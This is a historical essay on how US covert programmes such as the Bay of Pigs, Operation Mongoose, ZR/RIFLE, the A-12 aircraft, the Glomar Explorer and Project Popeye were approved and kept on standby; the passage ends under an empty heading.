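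They disagreed about how much the cancelled air strike mattered. Kirkpatrick warned against treating the cancellation as the chief cause of failure, because Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000 and would probably have crushed the landing in the end. The CIA hoped the landing would set off an uprising, but it had no organised resistance ready to join in. Castro's police had arrested tens of thousands of suspects after the raids of 15 April.

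### Momentum and bad information

One explanation for the failure is that earlier approvals created a momentum that later reviewers could not stop. The State Department's *Meeting with President on May 16, 1961* (1961) records the study group's interim finding that after March 1960 the government never formally reviewed whether it needed a paramilitary operation at all. The group also found that Kennedy had many doubts but was under pressure to use the exile brigade quickly or disband it. The document is a draft, probably by Taylor, and the White House apparently never cleared it.

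Kirkpatrick's evidence supports the same conclusion. The exiles were growing restive, Guatemala wanted the CIA to remove them from its territory, and the rainy season was close. The agency had told Kennedy in February that within about six months at most, it would take a sizeable organised military force to overthrow Castro. Cancelling the invasion would have sent home more than a thousand disappointed men, who would have described what they had been doing. The CIA therefore could not keep the brigade ready while Kennedy waited for better information, which made it a poor standby capability.

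Kennedy could still refuse to approve the invasion, despite its momentum. In February, after the CIA learned that he would not decide for at least two weeks, it postponed expanding the brigade to 1,000 men. His objections later changed the plan, and the arrangements for Vieques gave him a workable way to cancel it. But most of the reviews after January were about how to invade without revealing American involvement, and the brigade's existence made it harder to ask whether to invade at all.

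The other explanation is that the people approving the plan did not know enough. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Taylor's inquiry established that Kennedy received daily intelligence and heard it discussed at meetings but never had a special intelligence briefing on the operation. The CIA's paper of 11 March estimated that Cuba had 1,200 guerrillas and another 1,000 people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. A month later the agency's figure was "nearly 7,000 insurgents", which Kirkpatrick thought covered potential rebels or people who merely opposed Castro. The Joint Chiefs assumed that large numbers of insurgents would join immediately, that the exiles would control the air, and that a beaten brigade could take to the hills, though the last assumption was plainly wrong at Zapata.

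Better information was available. Kirkpatrick found clear warnings in the latest American intelligence studies that the plan needed a calm reappraisal. The CIA did not submit the project to its own review committee, and Dulles relied for military advice on officers who were building the force. American newspapers had reported on the recruitment and training for more than three months, sometimes accurately, so even without a secret briefing Kennedy had reason to doubt that he could deny involvement.

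Bad information best explains Kennedy's mistake in cancelling the air strike, since he was plainly willing to intervene but the people who could have told him what cancelling it would do did not. Momentum better explains his mistake in letting the landing proceed despite his doubts. It probably also made the information worse, because the officers who knew most about the operation had spent months trying to make it happen. Kirkpatrick thought they should have told the president that success had become doubtful and should have advised him to halt the operation.

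### Operation Mongoose

The United States still aimed to remove Castro after the defeat. Within three weeks the National Security Council had agreed to seek his downfall, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The Cuba Study Group reported that the people it had consulted generally felt there could be "no long-term living with Castro as a neighbor". In November 1961 Kennedy authorised Operation Mongoose, a programme of propaganda, sabotage and paramilitary action to overthrow him.

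Mongoose had its own approval committee, the Special Group (Augmented), which was the ordinary Special Group plus Robert Kennedy and Taylor. Taylor chaired it. Brigadier General Edward Lansdale, from the Defense Department, coordinated the programme across agencies, and CIA officer William Harvey ran his agency's part.

In *Program review by Brigadier General Lansdale*, dated 20 February 1962, Lansdale urged quick action, arguing that Cubans were losing hope and that delay hurt the United States. The State Department's *Program Review* records that the committee cut his plan back on 26 February, asking for one that covered only intelligence collection. On 1 March the committee made intelligence the immediate objective for the next three months, required any other action to be inconspicuous, and promised a new decision at the end of May.

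The committee's guidelines of 14 March, reproduced in State Department records, put the collection of "hard intelligence" first and extended this phase to roughly the end of July. This was a better use of staging than the approvals of 1960, because the committee authorised a limited first step that might show whether a revolt was possible before the CIA had raised another army. President Kennedy doubted in March that a revolt would happen.

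The first phase was devoted mainly to collecting information, but the options for the second were far more ambitious. State Department planning tables for the second phase include a political decision to send American forces into Cuba, although listing that option did not authorise it. Planners wanted any intervention to be fast and strong enough to limit the Soviet bloc's response.

CIA officers complained that having to get detailed approval in advance stifled their operations. John Prados and Arturo Jimenez-Bacardi lend this some support in their National Security Archive account, where they write that the president encouraged Lansdale but often drew back when asked to approve specific operations likely to attract attention. Robert Kennedy, meanwhile, was telling officials that there was "no excuse for failure", so an officer who heard both messages had good reason to be frustrated.

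But the committee's control was incomplete. In 1962 the CIA's Miami station planned to contaminate a cargo of Cuban sugar bound for Eastern Europe. By the time the Special Group (Augmented) heard of the plan, the ship carrying the sugar had already left port. U. Alexis Johnson, the State Department's member, recalled the episode in his account of the committee's work. A detailed review might have caught the risk that the plan could sicken people in countries whose opinion the United States was trying to influence.

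### A standby capability for assassination

Early in 1961, before Harvey took charge of Cuban operations, Bissell assigned him to create what the CIA called an "executive action" capability. The Church Committee's *Institutionalizing Assassination* explains that this meant research into ways of removing foreign leaders from power or making them ineffective, with killing as the most extreme. In 1967 the CIA's inspector general called it a "general standby capability" to carry out assassinations when required. The project shared its code name, ZR/RIFLE, with a genuine intelligence programme under Harvey that also served as cover.

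In 1960 Bissell had already asked his science adviser to review the agency's capability for "incapacitation and elimination". That spring an internal CIA panel, the Health Alteration Committee, unanimously recommended an operation to disable an Iraqi colonel for at least three months. The division proposing the operation wrote that it would not object if he died, and Bissell's deputy approved it on Bissell's behalf. According to the CIA's later account, the attempt never reached the colonel, who was later executed by an Iraqi firing squad.

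ZR/RIFLE itself involved studying the problems of assassination and using its one agent, QJ/WIN, to look for people who might be useful. Harvey testified that he recruited nobody for assassination and never drew up even a tentative list of targets. He, Bissell and Richard Helms, who succeeded Bissell as head of covert operations in 1962, all said that the CIA never used the general capability.

Harvey's surviving notes of meetings on 25 and 26 January 1961 describe assassination as "last resort beyond last resort and a confession of weakness" and include the instruction "never mention word assassination". This rule may have protected secrecy, but it also made senior officials less likely to understand exactly what they were being asked to tolerate.

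### Who asked for the capability?

Harvey told the Church Committee that, according to Bissell, the White House had urged the CIA more than once to create the capability. In 1967 the inspector general had quoted a note in which Harvey wrote the same thing, but the note no longer existed by 1975. Bissell had not told Harvey who in the White House had made the request, and Harvey thought it would have been improper to ask.

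| Witness | Had the White House urged it? | What the testimony rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Yes, more than once, according to Bissell | Memory and a missing note |
| Bissell, June 1975 | Apparently, though the idea may have come from inside the CIA | No specific memory; he accepted Harvey's note |
| Bissell, July 1975 | No; he told Bundy after creating it | Harvey's dated notes and calls to Bundy and Rostow |
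| Bundy | No; the CIA was testing his reaction | Memory of a talk in early 1961 |
| Rostow | He had never heard of the project | Memory |

At first Bissell thought any request had probably come from Bundy or Walt Rostow, another White House adviser. He changed his account after the committee showed him Harvey's notes, which proved that Harvey was already at work five days after Kennedy's inauguration. Bundy said the chance that he had discussed the project by then was "near zero". Bissell also pointed out that the CIA routinely created capabilities before it knew whether anyone would use them, so an assignment without an outside request would not have been unusual.

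The dates make it unlikely that Kennedy's staff prompted the project. Eisenhower's White House could have requested it, since Harvey thought Bissell might have first raised the subject in early January. But the committee found no evidence pointing to the two Eisenhower aides responsible for national security, and both denied knowing about the project. Bissell also revised his account after telephone calls to the two men he had named, and the committee regarded all his testimony about the conversation with Bundy as "speculative reconstruction". The CIA probably started the project itself, but the evidence does not prove it.

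Bissell and Bundy largely agreed that Bissell told Bundy of a capability with no chosen target and that Bundy did nothing to stop it. Bundy testified that he gave no instruction but could not recall having "offered any impediment either". Bissell said the reaction could be called approval or "no objection", and suspected it had been somewhat more favourable than Bundy remembered, but neither man described a sign-off. An official who thinks he is hearing about research may see no need to object, and the person briefing him may take that as permission.

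### Bundy's two conditions

Bundy said he had not pursued the matter because ZR/RIFLE "was not an operational activity". It would become one only if somebody wanted, requested or gave guidance for planning against a particular person, and a decision was then made to move against that person. He believed neither had happened.

These divisions between study, planning and use are sensible, but Bundy described them in 1975 as the basis of his own belief. Nothing indicates that he gave them to Bissell as written conditions in 1961, or named the official who would have to make each decision. Bissell did say that anyone taking overt steps to use the capability would have needed more formal and explicit approval.

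The CIA had already been plotting to kill Castro, using contacts in organised crime. Bissell and Bundy both testified that their conversation did not touch on any actual plot, and Bissell confirmed that he had not told Bundy about those against Castro. He conceded that he might have mentioned Castro as an example of a possible target. Bundy was therefore judging a supposedly theoretical capability without knowing that the agency was trying to kill Castro. Bissell did not expect Bundy to tell the president even about the general project, and Bundy testified that, as far as he could recall, he had not.

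The same uncertainty existed inside the CIA. Bissell was "quite certain" that Dulles knew about ZR/RIFLE, though partly because he assumed somebody would have told him. Harvey said formally telling the director was "a bridge we did not cross". He would have told him only once there was a specific target, operation or recruitment. John McCone, who replaced Dulles in November 1961, testified that he knew nothing of the project. The Church Committee found that it also fell outside the Special Group's review, even though Harvey answered to the Special Group (Augmented) for other work.

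### The inactive contact

In November 1961 (on the 15th, according to Harvey's notes), Bissell told Harvey to take over the CIA's contact with John Rosselli, one of the underworld figures in the earlier plots against Castro. Bissell gave him the task as part of ZR/RIFLE, while Harvey was moving to his new job running CIA operations against Cuba. Kennedy authorised Mongoose the same month.

Bissell testified that the plot had "been stood down after the Bay of Pigs" and that Harvey was taking over "an inactive contact". Both men said their meeting concerned planning and research, not an operation against Castro. But Bissell accepted that the CIA had originally used Rosselli to try to kill Castro, and that it would have had little reason to keep the contact unless it might revive the plot. Harvey revived the plot in April 1962, after Bissell had left the CIA.

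Helms denied that the standby project had become part of the attempts on Castro. "In my mind those lines never crossed," he testified. The inspector general's 1967 report partly supports him, because it found no sign that the CIA had ever used the capability built around QJ/WIN. But it also concluded that Harvey ran the Castro plot as one aspect of ZR/RIFLE after he took over Cuban operations. Bissell said that the underworld contact had been made part of the project and that "they became one".

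Helms may have been right that nobody sent QJ/WIN to kill Castro. But the same officer ran the general project and handled the contact for the plot against Castro, which he had received as part of the project. He had the impression that both were fully authorised, although he could not say that the White House had approved the plot. A standby rule is weak when the person keeping a capability in reserve can also decide when to use it.

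By his own rule, Harvey should have told the director, McCone, about the revival, since the CIA now had a named target and an active operation. The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) found that neither Harvey nor Helms briefed McCone about the plots. Robert Kennedy did learn, at a formal briefing on 7 May 1962, that the earlier underworld operation had involved an attempt on Castro's life. The committee also examined whether Kennedy had been led to believe that the operation was over, although Harvey had restarted it the month before.

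## Reconnaissance held ready: the A-12 aircraft and the Glomar Explorer, 1964 to 1975

William Harvey revived the plot against Castro without asking anyone outside the CIA, but the agency needed outside permission to use the A-12, the spy plane it developed to replace the U-2. For more than seventeen months it asked to send the plane to Asia, and senior officials kept refusing while requiring the plane to stay ready. In the 1970s the CIA also needed permission to use the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship it had built to lift a Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. Nixon approved one attempt. Newspapers exposed the project while the CIA was preparing a second attempt under his successor, Gerald Ford.

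### An aircraft that lost its first target

The A-12 could fly at three times the speed of sound and above 80,000 feet. Its development was staged. *The Oxcart Story*, a formerly secret CIA history by McIninch, records that Eisenhower approved further studies in late 1958 and the full programme in July 1959. *Archangel* (Robarge, 2012), a later history by the agency's chief historian, adds that officials chose Lockheed's design that August on condition that the company prove, within four months and with $4.5 million, that it could make the aircraft harder for radar to detect. The CIA ordered 12 aircraft only after tests showed that it could. Lockheed's original price of $96.6 million soon proved too low.

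By the time the A-12 first flew, in 1962, nobody seriously intended to send it over the Soviet Union. The loss of Powers's U-2 had made such flights politically unacceptable, and satellites were photographing the same targets. The A-12 programme, code-named OXCART, needed a new purpose.

Cuba was the first candidate for A-12 flights. In the summer of 1964 Khrushchev threatened that U-2s flying over the island would be shot down after the American elections in November. The CIA's acting director, Marshall Carter, gave the A-12 programme three months to prepare for Cuban flights, under the name SKYLARK. By 5 November it could send an A-12 over Cuba at two weeks' notice, though at reduced speed, with fewer aircraft and pilots than planned, and with only one of several devices meant to defeat enemy radar and missiles. A panel of officials judged that the first few flights would be safe without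 the other devices. According to Robarge, however, the CIA's technical officers thought that the Cubans would certainly detect the aircraft and could shoot it down. Khrushchev's threat came to nothing and the U-2s proved adequate, so the A-12 never flew over Cuba.

China was a more serious prospect. On 18 March 1965 McCone, the CIA's director, met McNamara, the defence secretary, and his deputy, Cyrus Vance, to discuss the growing danger to U-2s and drones there. They agreed to make all the preparations needed to fly the A-12 from the island of Okinawa, including construction, and to spend whatever was required. They did not authorise anyone to move the aircraft there or to fly it over China. The decision to fly "can only be made by the President", according to their memorandum. Nobody had recorded such limits when Eisenhower let work start on "other preparations" for Cuba in 1960. This time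 the CIA had little doubt about what it could do next. Vance released $3.7 million for facilities at Kadena air base, and the plan became known as BLACK SHIELD.

| Date | Request | What officials allowed | What they reserved or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to November 1964 | Readiness for Cuba (SKYLARK) | A detachment able to fly at two weeks' notice | Any flight over Cuba |
| 18 March 1965 | Preparation for flights over China (BLACK SHIELD) | Construction, spending and all other preparations | Moving the aircraft to Okinawa; flights over China |
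| Early December 1965 | Deployment to the Far East | Readiness to deploy within 21 days | Deployment |
| 1966 | Deployment, with flights over North Vietnam, China or both | Continued readiness | Deployment and flights |
| September 1966 | Flights over Cuba | Nothing new | Flights over Cuba |
| 16 May 1967 | Deployment to look for missiles in North Vietnam | Deployment and flights over North Vietnam | Flights over other countries |

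### Refused, but ready in 21 days

At first the A-12 was not fit to deploy. During 1965 its wiring kept failing in the heat of high-speed flight, and its fuel tanks were hard to seal. In August Lockheed's chief designer moved to the Nevada test site to take charge. The CIA declared the aircraft operationally ready in November, and early in December it formally asked the 303 Committee to send the A-12 to the Far East.

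The committee refused, but it ordered the CIA to take every step short of moving aircraft to Kadena, so that they could deploy within 21 days at any time after 1 January 1966. This was an unusually useful way to approve readiness alone, because the CIA had a standard that somebody could check and the president knew how soon the aircraft could deploy if he changed his mind.

Over the following year the committee approved none of the CIA's five requests to deploy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to Eisenhower's board of consultants, generally supported the agency. They argued that the United States needed better intelligence, especially on whether China was massing forces to intervene in Vietnam. In November 1965 the CIA's senior analysts had predicted that China would soon track the aircraft but would not start a diplomatic dispute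 unless it shot one down. They thought North Vietnam, already under heavy American bombing, would attach little extra importance to being photographed.

U. Alexis Johnson, for the State Department, opposed deployment, as did McNamara and Vance. They did not think the need was urgent enough to justify the political risk of basing the aircraft on Okinawa, where its presence would almost certainly become known and Japanese and other propagandists could exploit it. They also wanted to keep the A-12's abilities secret until a more pressing need arose. On 12 August 1966 Lyndon Johnson heard both sides and upheld the committee's majority. In September the committee also rejected flights over Cuba, which CIA officials had wanted partly to test the A-12's electronic defences. It judged that the flights "would disturb the existing calm" in relations there.

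The opponents' argument about revealing the aircraft was a case for preserving an option. Once China or the Soviet Union had seen an A-12 in action, the United States could not take that knowledge back. But keeping the aircraft in reserve made sense only if it would still be valuable later, and its advantage was temporary. In 1959 Bissell and Lockheed's designer had agreed that there would be time for only one more generation of spy planes before satellites took over.

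The critics had a stronger case on urgency. China did not enter the war, and Robarge concedes that important parts of the A-12's propulsion system still needed correction after the CIA had declared it ready. He also reports a less principled reason for the refusals, which was that some officials were reluctant to use an aircraft the government was already thinking of scrapping. McIninch and Robarge both wrote for the CIA, which lost these arguments, but their accounts of its opponents' reasons show that the refusals were not mere obstruction.

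### The vote to end the programme

The Bureau of the Budget had begun questioning the A-12's cost in November 1965, the month the CIA declared the aircraft ready. The Air Force was buying the SR-71, a two-seat version of the same design, and budget officials doubted that the government needed both fleets. Four officials met on 12 December 1966 to decide what to do. Vance, the budget director Charles Schultze and the president's science adviser, Donald Hornig, voted to end the A-12 programme. Helms, by then the CIA's director, voted to have the agency and the Air Force share the SR-71s.

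Four days later Helms said he had new information that the SR-71 was having serious technical problems. He now wanted to keep the A-12, and he asked the budget bureau to delay its recommendation until another meeting in January. The bureau sent the recommendation to the president anyway. On 28 December Johnson ordered the programme closed by 1 January 1968, although the aircraft had not yet flown an operational mission.

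The earlier refusals had probably weakened the case for keeping the A-12, because an aircraft without missions had no photographs to justify its cost. This interpretation is supported by what happened after it began flying missions, when Walt Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, some members of Congress and two of the president's advisory bodies began to have doubts about closing the programme.

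The government had decided to scrap the aircraft, but the CIA still had to keep it on standby in case the government chose to use it first. Until July 1967, the CIA had to be able to deploy it to the Far East within 15 days and fly it over Cuba within seven.

### Approval at lunch

The more pressing need arose in spring 1967, when officials in Washington began to fear that North Vietnam would acquire surface-to-surface missiles and that the United States would be unable to detect them. Johnson asked for proposals. The CIA again suggested the A-12, which had a better camera than the U-2 or the drones and was harder to shoot down. The State and Defense members of the 303 Committee began to reconsider the need for the flights and their political risks.

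Helms did not wait for the officials reviewing deployment to finish. He sent the committee another formal request, and on 16 May he raised the matter at Johnson's regular Tuesday lunch. Johnson agreed, and Rostow formally conveyed the decision later that day. The president was entitled to decide without the committee, which only made recommendations. But because Helms went to him directly, the officials who had resisted deployment lost the chance to complete their review or propose conditions.

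The CIA had used the delay to shorten its deployment plan from 21 days to 15. Transport aircraft began flying people and equipment to Kadena on 17 May, and the first A-12 arrived on 22 May. American officials told the prime ministers of Japan and Thailand, among other leaders, about the deployment, and McIninch describes their reactions as favourable. This is some evidence that the critics in 1966 had overestimated the political risk, although the Japanese prime minister's private reaction does not show how the public would have responded. The first mission took off in heavy rain on 31 May, 15 days after Johnson's approval.

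Johnson's decision covered both the deployment to Okinawa and the flights over North Vietnam. The A-12 flew so fast that its turning radius was 86 miles, and on some routes it might have had to enter Chinese airspace to turn round. Even if officials reserved flights over China for a separate decision, approving those routes over North Vietnam meant risking entry into Chinese airspace.

### Fifty-eight alerts and 29 flights

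Project headquarters in Washington planned and controlled every mission. If the forecast was good, headquarters alerted Kadena 28 to 30 hours before take-off. It checked the weather again 12 hours before take-off and gave the final go or no-go decision two hours before.

| Period | Missions alerted | Missions flown |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May to 15 August 1967 | 15 | 7 |
| 16 August to 31 December 1967 | 26 | 15 |
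| 1 January to 31 March 1968 | 15 | 6 |
| 1 April to 9 June 1968 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 58 | 29 |

Half of the alerts ended without a flight. According to Robarge, bad weather caused 26 of the 29 cancellations, and operational decisions caused the other three. The late checkpoints were for confirming that the camera could photograph something and that the aircraft could refuel and land, not for reconsidering whether the mission was wise.

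Officials did reconsider the risks when the A-12 came under fire or when they wanted to send it to a new country. On 30 October 1967 North Vietnamese forces fired at least six missiles at an A-12 near Hanoi, and a piece of metal lodged close to its fuel tank. Helms suspended the missions, and none flew until 8 December. In January 1968 North Korea seized the Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson approved an A-12 flight over the country the next day, despite some initial reluctance to offer such a tempting target. The State Department resisted a second flight until a general involved in the project assured Rusk that a failing aircraft would be highly unlikely to come down in North Korea or China. Rusk also suggested changes to the route. The 303 Committee then approved two more missions over North Korea, and the second of these, on 6 May, was the A-12's last. (McIninch dates it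 to 8 May.)

Johnson had allowed the flights in order to find out whether North Vietnam had surface-to-surface missiles. By mid-July 1967, after no more than seven missions, analysts had concluded with high confidence that it had none. This removed a reason to fear that the war was about to escalate. Later missions photographed anti-aircraft missile sites, airfields, ports and supply routes, and military planners used the pictures to choose safer and more effective routes for bombers.

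American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam well before the A-12 or SR-71 flew there. Rostow's later claim that Johnson would never have allowed tactical air operations over the North without photographs from these planes therefore cannot be right as it stands. But if the photographs made bombing missions safer in 1967, they would probably have done so in 1966 too. The opponents of deployment spared the government a political risk but may have left American aircrews in more danger.

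### Raising a submarine under commercial cover

In July 1969 John Parangosky, who had helped to manage OXCART, took charge of AZORIAN, another secret CIA engineering project, which aimed to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The K-129, which carried nuclear missiles and coding equipment, had sunk with its crew in 1968 about 1,560 miles northwest of Hawaii, where the sea is more than three miles deep. To recover it, the CIA needed a specially designed ship that could lower a giant claw on a long string of pipe.

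The CIA could not hide a ship of that size, so it disguised the ship's purpose. Howard Hughes, a reclusive industrialist, agreed to pose as the owner, with deep-sea mining as the cover story. A May 1974 memorandum to Kissinger, quoted by the Star-Advertiser, listed among Hughes's qualifications that "he habitually operates in secrecy" and that press stories about him ranged "from the truth to utter fiction".

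In *Project Azorian* (2010), Aid, Burr and Blanton trace the decisions through the CIA's declassified history. Nixon approved the task force in August 1969. Senior intelligence officials at first gave the operation a 10% chance of success. Cost overruns nearly ended it in August 1971, but on 4 October the CIA received authority to proceed, and six weeks later the shipyard laid the keel.

The project faced its hardest review in 1972. The executive committee overseeing it worried that, by the time the ship was ready in 1974, improving relations with Moscow might lead a president to refuse the mission. In July it asked the 40 Committee to review the project again. This was a sensible use of staging, because officials were asking whether they would ever approve the ship's use while they were still paying for it.

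The answers were mostly discouraging. The deputy secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Navy, the Pentagon's intelligence chief and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) all recommended ending the project. They objected to its rising cost and political risks, and thought the CIA was probably overestimating the value of the intelligence. The last objection was especially serious because several of them would have been among the main users of that intelligence. Robarge (2012), in *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*, credits Helms with persuading Kissinger and Nixon to continue anyway. Nixon gave the order on 11 December 1972.

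By 1974 William Colby was the CIA's director and chaired the United States Intelligence Board, which set priorities for collecting intelligence. That May he sent the board's latest assessment of the submarine to Kissinger, who chaired the 40 Committee. Colby's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the United States Intelligence Board* explains that the board had assumed the mission would succeed. The working group behind the assessment had not considered technical or political feasibility. Somebody else therefore had to weigh the submarine's value against the chance of recovering it. If the odds had still been 10%, the expected value would have been only a tenth as much, before allowing for the Soviet reaction.

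On 7 June Nixon approved the mission on condition that recovery work did not begin until he had returned on 3 July from a summit in Moscow. In 1960 Eisenhower's deadline had put the last U-2 flight two weeks before a summit, and the flight's failure wrecked the summit. Nixon scheduled the recovery after his summit, so a failure could still damage later relations but not the summit itself.

The Glomar Explorer reached the site on 4 July, and after that the mission director had to make some of the most dangerous decisions himself. Two Soviet naval vessels watched the ship for most of two weeks, and one came within 200 yards. The director had crates stacked on the helicopter deck to stop anyone landing. The crew prepared to destroy secret material if Soviet sailors tried to board, but nobody issued them guns. Any American force that could have protected the ship was days away.

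The lift began on 1 August. The claw had risen more than 6,700 feet when two of its arms snapped, and nearly 100 feet of the wreck fell back to the seabed. Engineers later blamed brittle steel and the extra force needed to push the claw into an unexpectedly hard ocean floor. The lost section contained a missile and possibly some of the coding equipment the CIA most wanted.

Accounts of what the project achieved differ widely. Bennett (2024), in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*, cites Colby's French memoirs, which put the recovered part at about a third of the target. A panel of Russian experts concluded in 1993 that the CIA had obtained at least two nuclear torpedoes. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* calls the project one of the agency's greatest intelligence coups, but the CIA historian Robarge accepts that it failed in its main purpose. Bennett argues that historians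 still cannot tell what the ship recovered, because the CIA has kept so many of its records secret.

### The argument for going back

Ford became president on 9 August, the day after the crew secured the wreckage in the ship's hold. On 25 September Kissinger warned him that the State Department opposed an action connected with the project. "State disagrees. They always have," he said, according to a note in the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. Kissinger was by then both secretary of state and national security adviser, so he led the objecting department and chaired the committee that had to judge its objection. He told Ford that he had not overruled his officials, and Ford said he would review the arguments before authorising another attempt.

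The 40 Committee discussed the second mission, code-named MATADOR, on 22 January 1975. Colby reported that the CIA had spent a further $20 million and would spend $5 million that month, leaving about $25 million to complete the job. The State Department minutes record that Joseph Sisco, the department's representative, was more opposed than before. He thought the risks had grown and the likely return did not justify the expense. The DIA also objected because it expected little intelligence and thought going back to the same spot would arouse Soviet interest.

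William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, argued for going ahead because most of the money was already spent. He said the gain could not have justified a new request for $250 million, but another $25 million or $30 million would finish the work. Albert Hall, a senior Defense Department official, said he had originally opposed the operation but wanted to complete it because so much had been done.

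Clements was right to leave past spending out of the calculation, whereas Hall treated it as a reason to continue. But Clements's calculation was incomplete, because it did not put a price on the Soviet reaction that Sisco feared or on the danger to the ship, which Colby hoped to sell afterwards for $40 million or $50 million. Staged approval also made Clements's argument easier to accept. By the time officials knew roughly what the whole project would cost, they were deciding only on the last part, so they could approve the completion of a project they would have rejected at the outset.

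Clements also wanted to test the claw system in deep water before risking another failure. The site had suitable weather for only about ten weeks a year, between July and mid-September, and Colby said a test would use all but two of them. The test might have given officials the information they needed, but Clements thought waiting another year would be too great a security risk.

Kissinger asked Sisco to write a short statement of his objections for Ford. He also said he thought the original approval had been unanimous, which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Ford in September. The next day he complained to Ford that committee members had been "making a record to protect themselves about AZORIAN". He saw this as a loss of nerve, but recording advice also gives officials a reason to state their opinions clearly, because they expect to answer for them.

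Kissinger wanted to limit how many people saw that record. A commission under the vice-president was investigating the CIA's activities inside the United States, and Colby thought he had to raise AZORIAN with it because of the Hughes connection. Kissinger told him he could not go before the commission, and Colby proposed asking the vice-president for an exemption.

### Exposure and a Soviet tug

Ford approved preparations for MATADOR on 6 February 1975. On 7 February by Kissinger's account, or 8 February according to Aid and colleagues, the Los Angeles Times reported that the CIA had hired Hughes to raise a Soviet submarine. Reporters had learned from the police about a burglary the previous June at a Hughes company. The newspaper reported that a document about the ship had been stolen, but the document had apparently never left the building, where a security guard found it and later destroyed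 it. The newspaper also placed the operation in the wrong ocean, and Colby persuaded many editors not to pursue the story. On 18 March the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the details, and other journalists followed.

Ford's advisers disagreed about how to respond. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, wanted to admit the bare facts because a denial would not be believable. Colby argued that Eisenhower's admission about the U-2 had made the crisis of 1960 worse and that confirming the story would pressure Moscow to react. The administration followed Colby's advice and said nothing.

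That silence made the project awkward to stop. In June, Kissinger told Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that preparations had continued partly because ending them abruptly would have confirmed the press reports. Officials had also hoped that the Soviet Union might still leave them a chance at a second recovery. But a Soviet tug had been at the site since 28 March and seemed very likely to stay. It could have stopped the work without attacking the Glomar Explorer, because an apparently accidental bump could have disabled the recovery equipment.

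On 5 June the 40 Committee reached what Kissinger called a "reluctant, but unanimous" conclusion that the risk was too great. Members considered postponing the mission but did not expect the Soviet position to change, so they recommended ending it. Ford approved the termination on 16 June. Robarge attributes the cancellation to the leaks and to complaints that AZORIAN had wasted money. Kissinger's memorandum is better evidence of the immediate reason because it contained the advice Ford acted on, but the leaks had brought the tug to the site.

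The policy of silence also continued after the mission ended. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records about the CIA's attempts to suppress the story, the agency replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that such records existed. A federal appeals court upheld this position in 1976. American agencies still use this reply, known as the Glomar response, and it makes it harder for outsiders to discover whether anyone approved a secret programme.

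### What standby cost and bought

Keeping the A-12 ready was expensive and dangerous even when it stayed in Nevada. By 1965 the test site had more than 1,800 people, and crews had to keep training at speeds and temperatures that few aircraft had ever reached. Two A-12s crashed between the first refusal in December 1965 and Johnson's approval. One of the pilots, Walter Ray, died in January 1967 after his aircraft ran out of fuel because of a faulty gauge. Over the life of the programme, accidents destroyed five A-12s and killed two pilots, and enemy fire destroyed no aircraft.

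In return, Johnson could have photographs of North Vietnam about two weeks after deciding he wanted them, and the CIA had time to correct faults and practise. The readiness order was probably worthwhile, because an urgent question arose and the CIA used the aircraft to answer it within two months. Refusing every request in 1966 is harder to justify, since by then the A-12 could have been collecting intelligence that commanders would have used.

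The money spent on MATADOR achieved far less. The CIA had committed about $25 million to it by the end of January 1975 and kept spending after the exposure, but the Glomar Explorer never sailed on this second mission. The ship had one target and a short season in which to reach it, so the CIA could not redirect it to a new crisis as it had redirected the A-12 from Cuba to Asia.

The A-12 was also better able than the Glomar Explorer to keep operating after it was discovered. When an A-12 crashed in January 1967, the Air Force announced the loss of an SR-71, which the public already knew about. Even after Chinese and North Vietnamese radar operators had tracked the A-12, it could still fly its missions because it was so hard to hit. The Glomar Explorer had to stay in one place for weeks with a claw hanging beneath it, and it depended on the Soviet Union not knowing why. Once newspapers had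 reported the reason, keeping the ship ready had little value except to avoid an official admission.

The ship did have a commercial use, as its cover story had claimed, but it spent 18 years laid up in California before being used for many years to drill for oil. The government eventually sold it for $20 million, half the lower figure Colby had mentioned in 1975, even before allowing for inflation.

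## Rainmaking, toxins and pathogen research since 1966

Project Popeye was the Defense Department's secret attempt to increase rainfall over North Vietnamese supply routes. Heavy rain fell there every summer anyway, so the project needed much less of a cover story than the Glomar Explorer, for which the CIA had to invent a mining venture. Officials approved a field test in 1966 and full operations in 1967, but they never found a reliable way to tell whether the extra rain made any difference. While the rainmaking flights continued, the CIA kept a small stock of poison that Nixon's orders should have eliminated. American research on dangerous pathogens also creates things that are hard to take back, but the government publishes its rules for approving the research.

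### The test of October 1966

North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of mostly unpaved routes through Laos. Each year the southwest monsoon soaked these roads until lorries could hardly use them. In 1966 the Pentagon's research office, under John Foster, proposed seeding clouds from aircraft to make the muddy season longer. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, from the Joint Chiefs' organisation, gave two senators a top-secret briefing on the project in March 1974. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974) includes that briefing.

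Civilian officials approved a test, and specialists from a Navy weapons laboratory in California supervised 56 seedings over southern Laos that October. *The VMFA-115 Rainmakers of SEA* (P-3 Publications), an account of the Marine squadron involved, places most of the flights over the valley of the Se Kong River. The squadron left the flights out of its regular reports.

Soyster told the senators that more than 85% of the clouds "reacted favorably". Historic Wings (2013), a popular aviation history site, reports that 82% of the clouds seeded in early experiments produced rain. If both figures describe the same 56 seedings, they differ by only about two clouds. A bigger weakness is that Soyster, who called the test scientifically controlled, gave no matching figure for unseeded clouds. Many tropical clouds grow and rain without help, so a high success rate means little without that comparison.

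On 9 November the American commander in the Pacific reported that cloud seeding could be a "valuable tactical weapon". The test had at best shown that crews could make individual clouds grow or rain. To learn whether the extra rain would stop lorries, the military would probably have to run the operation over a whole season.

### State's conditions

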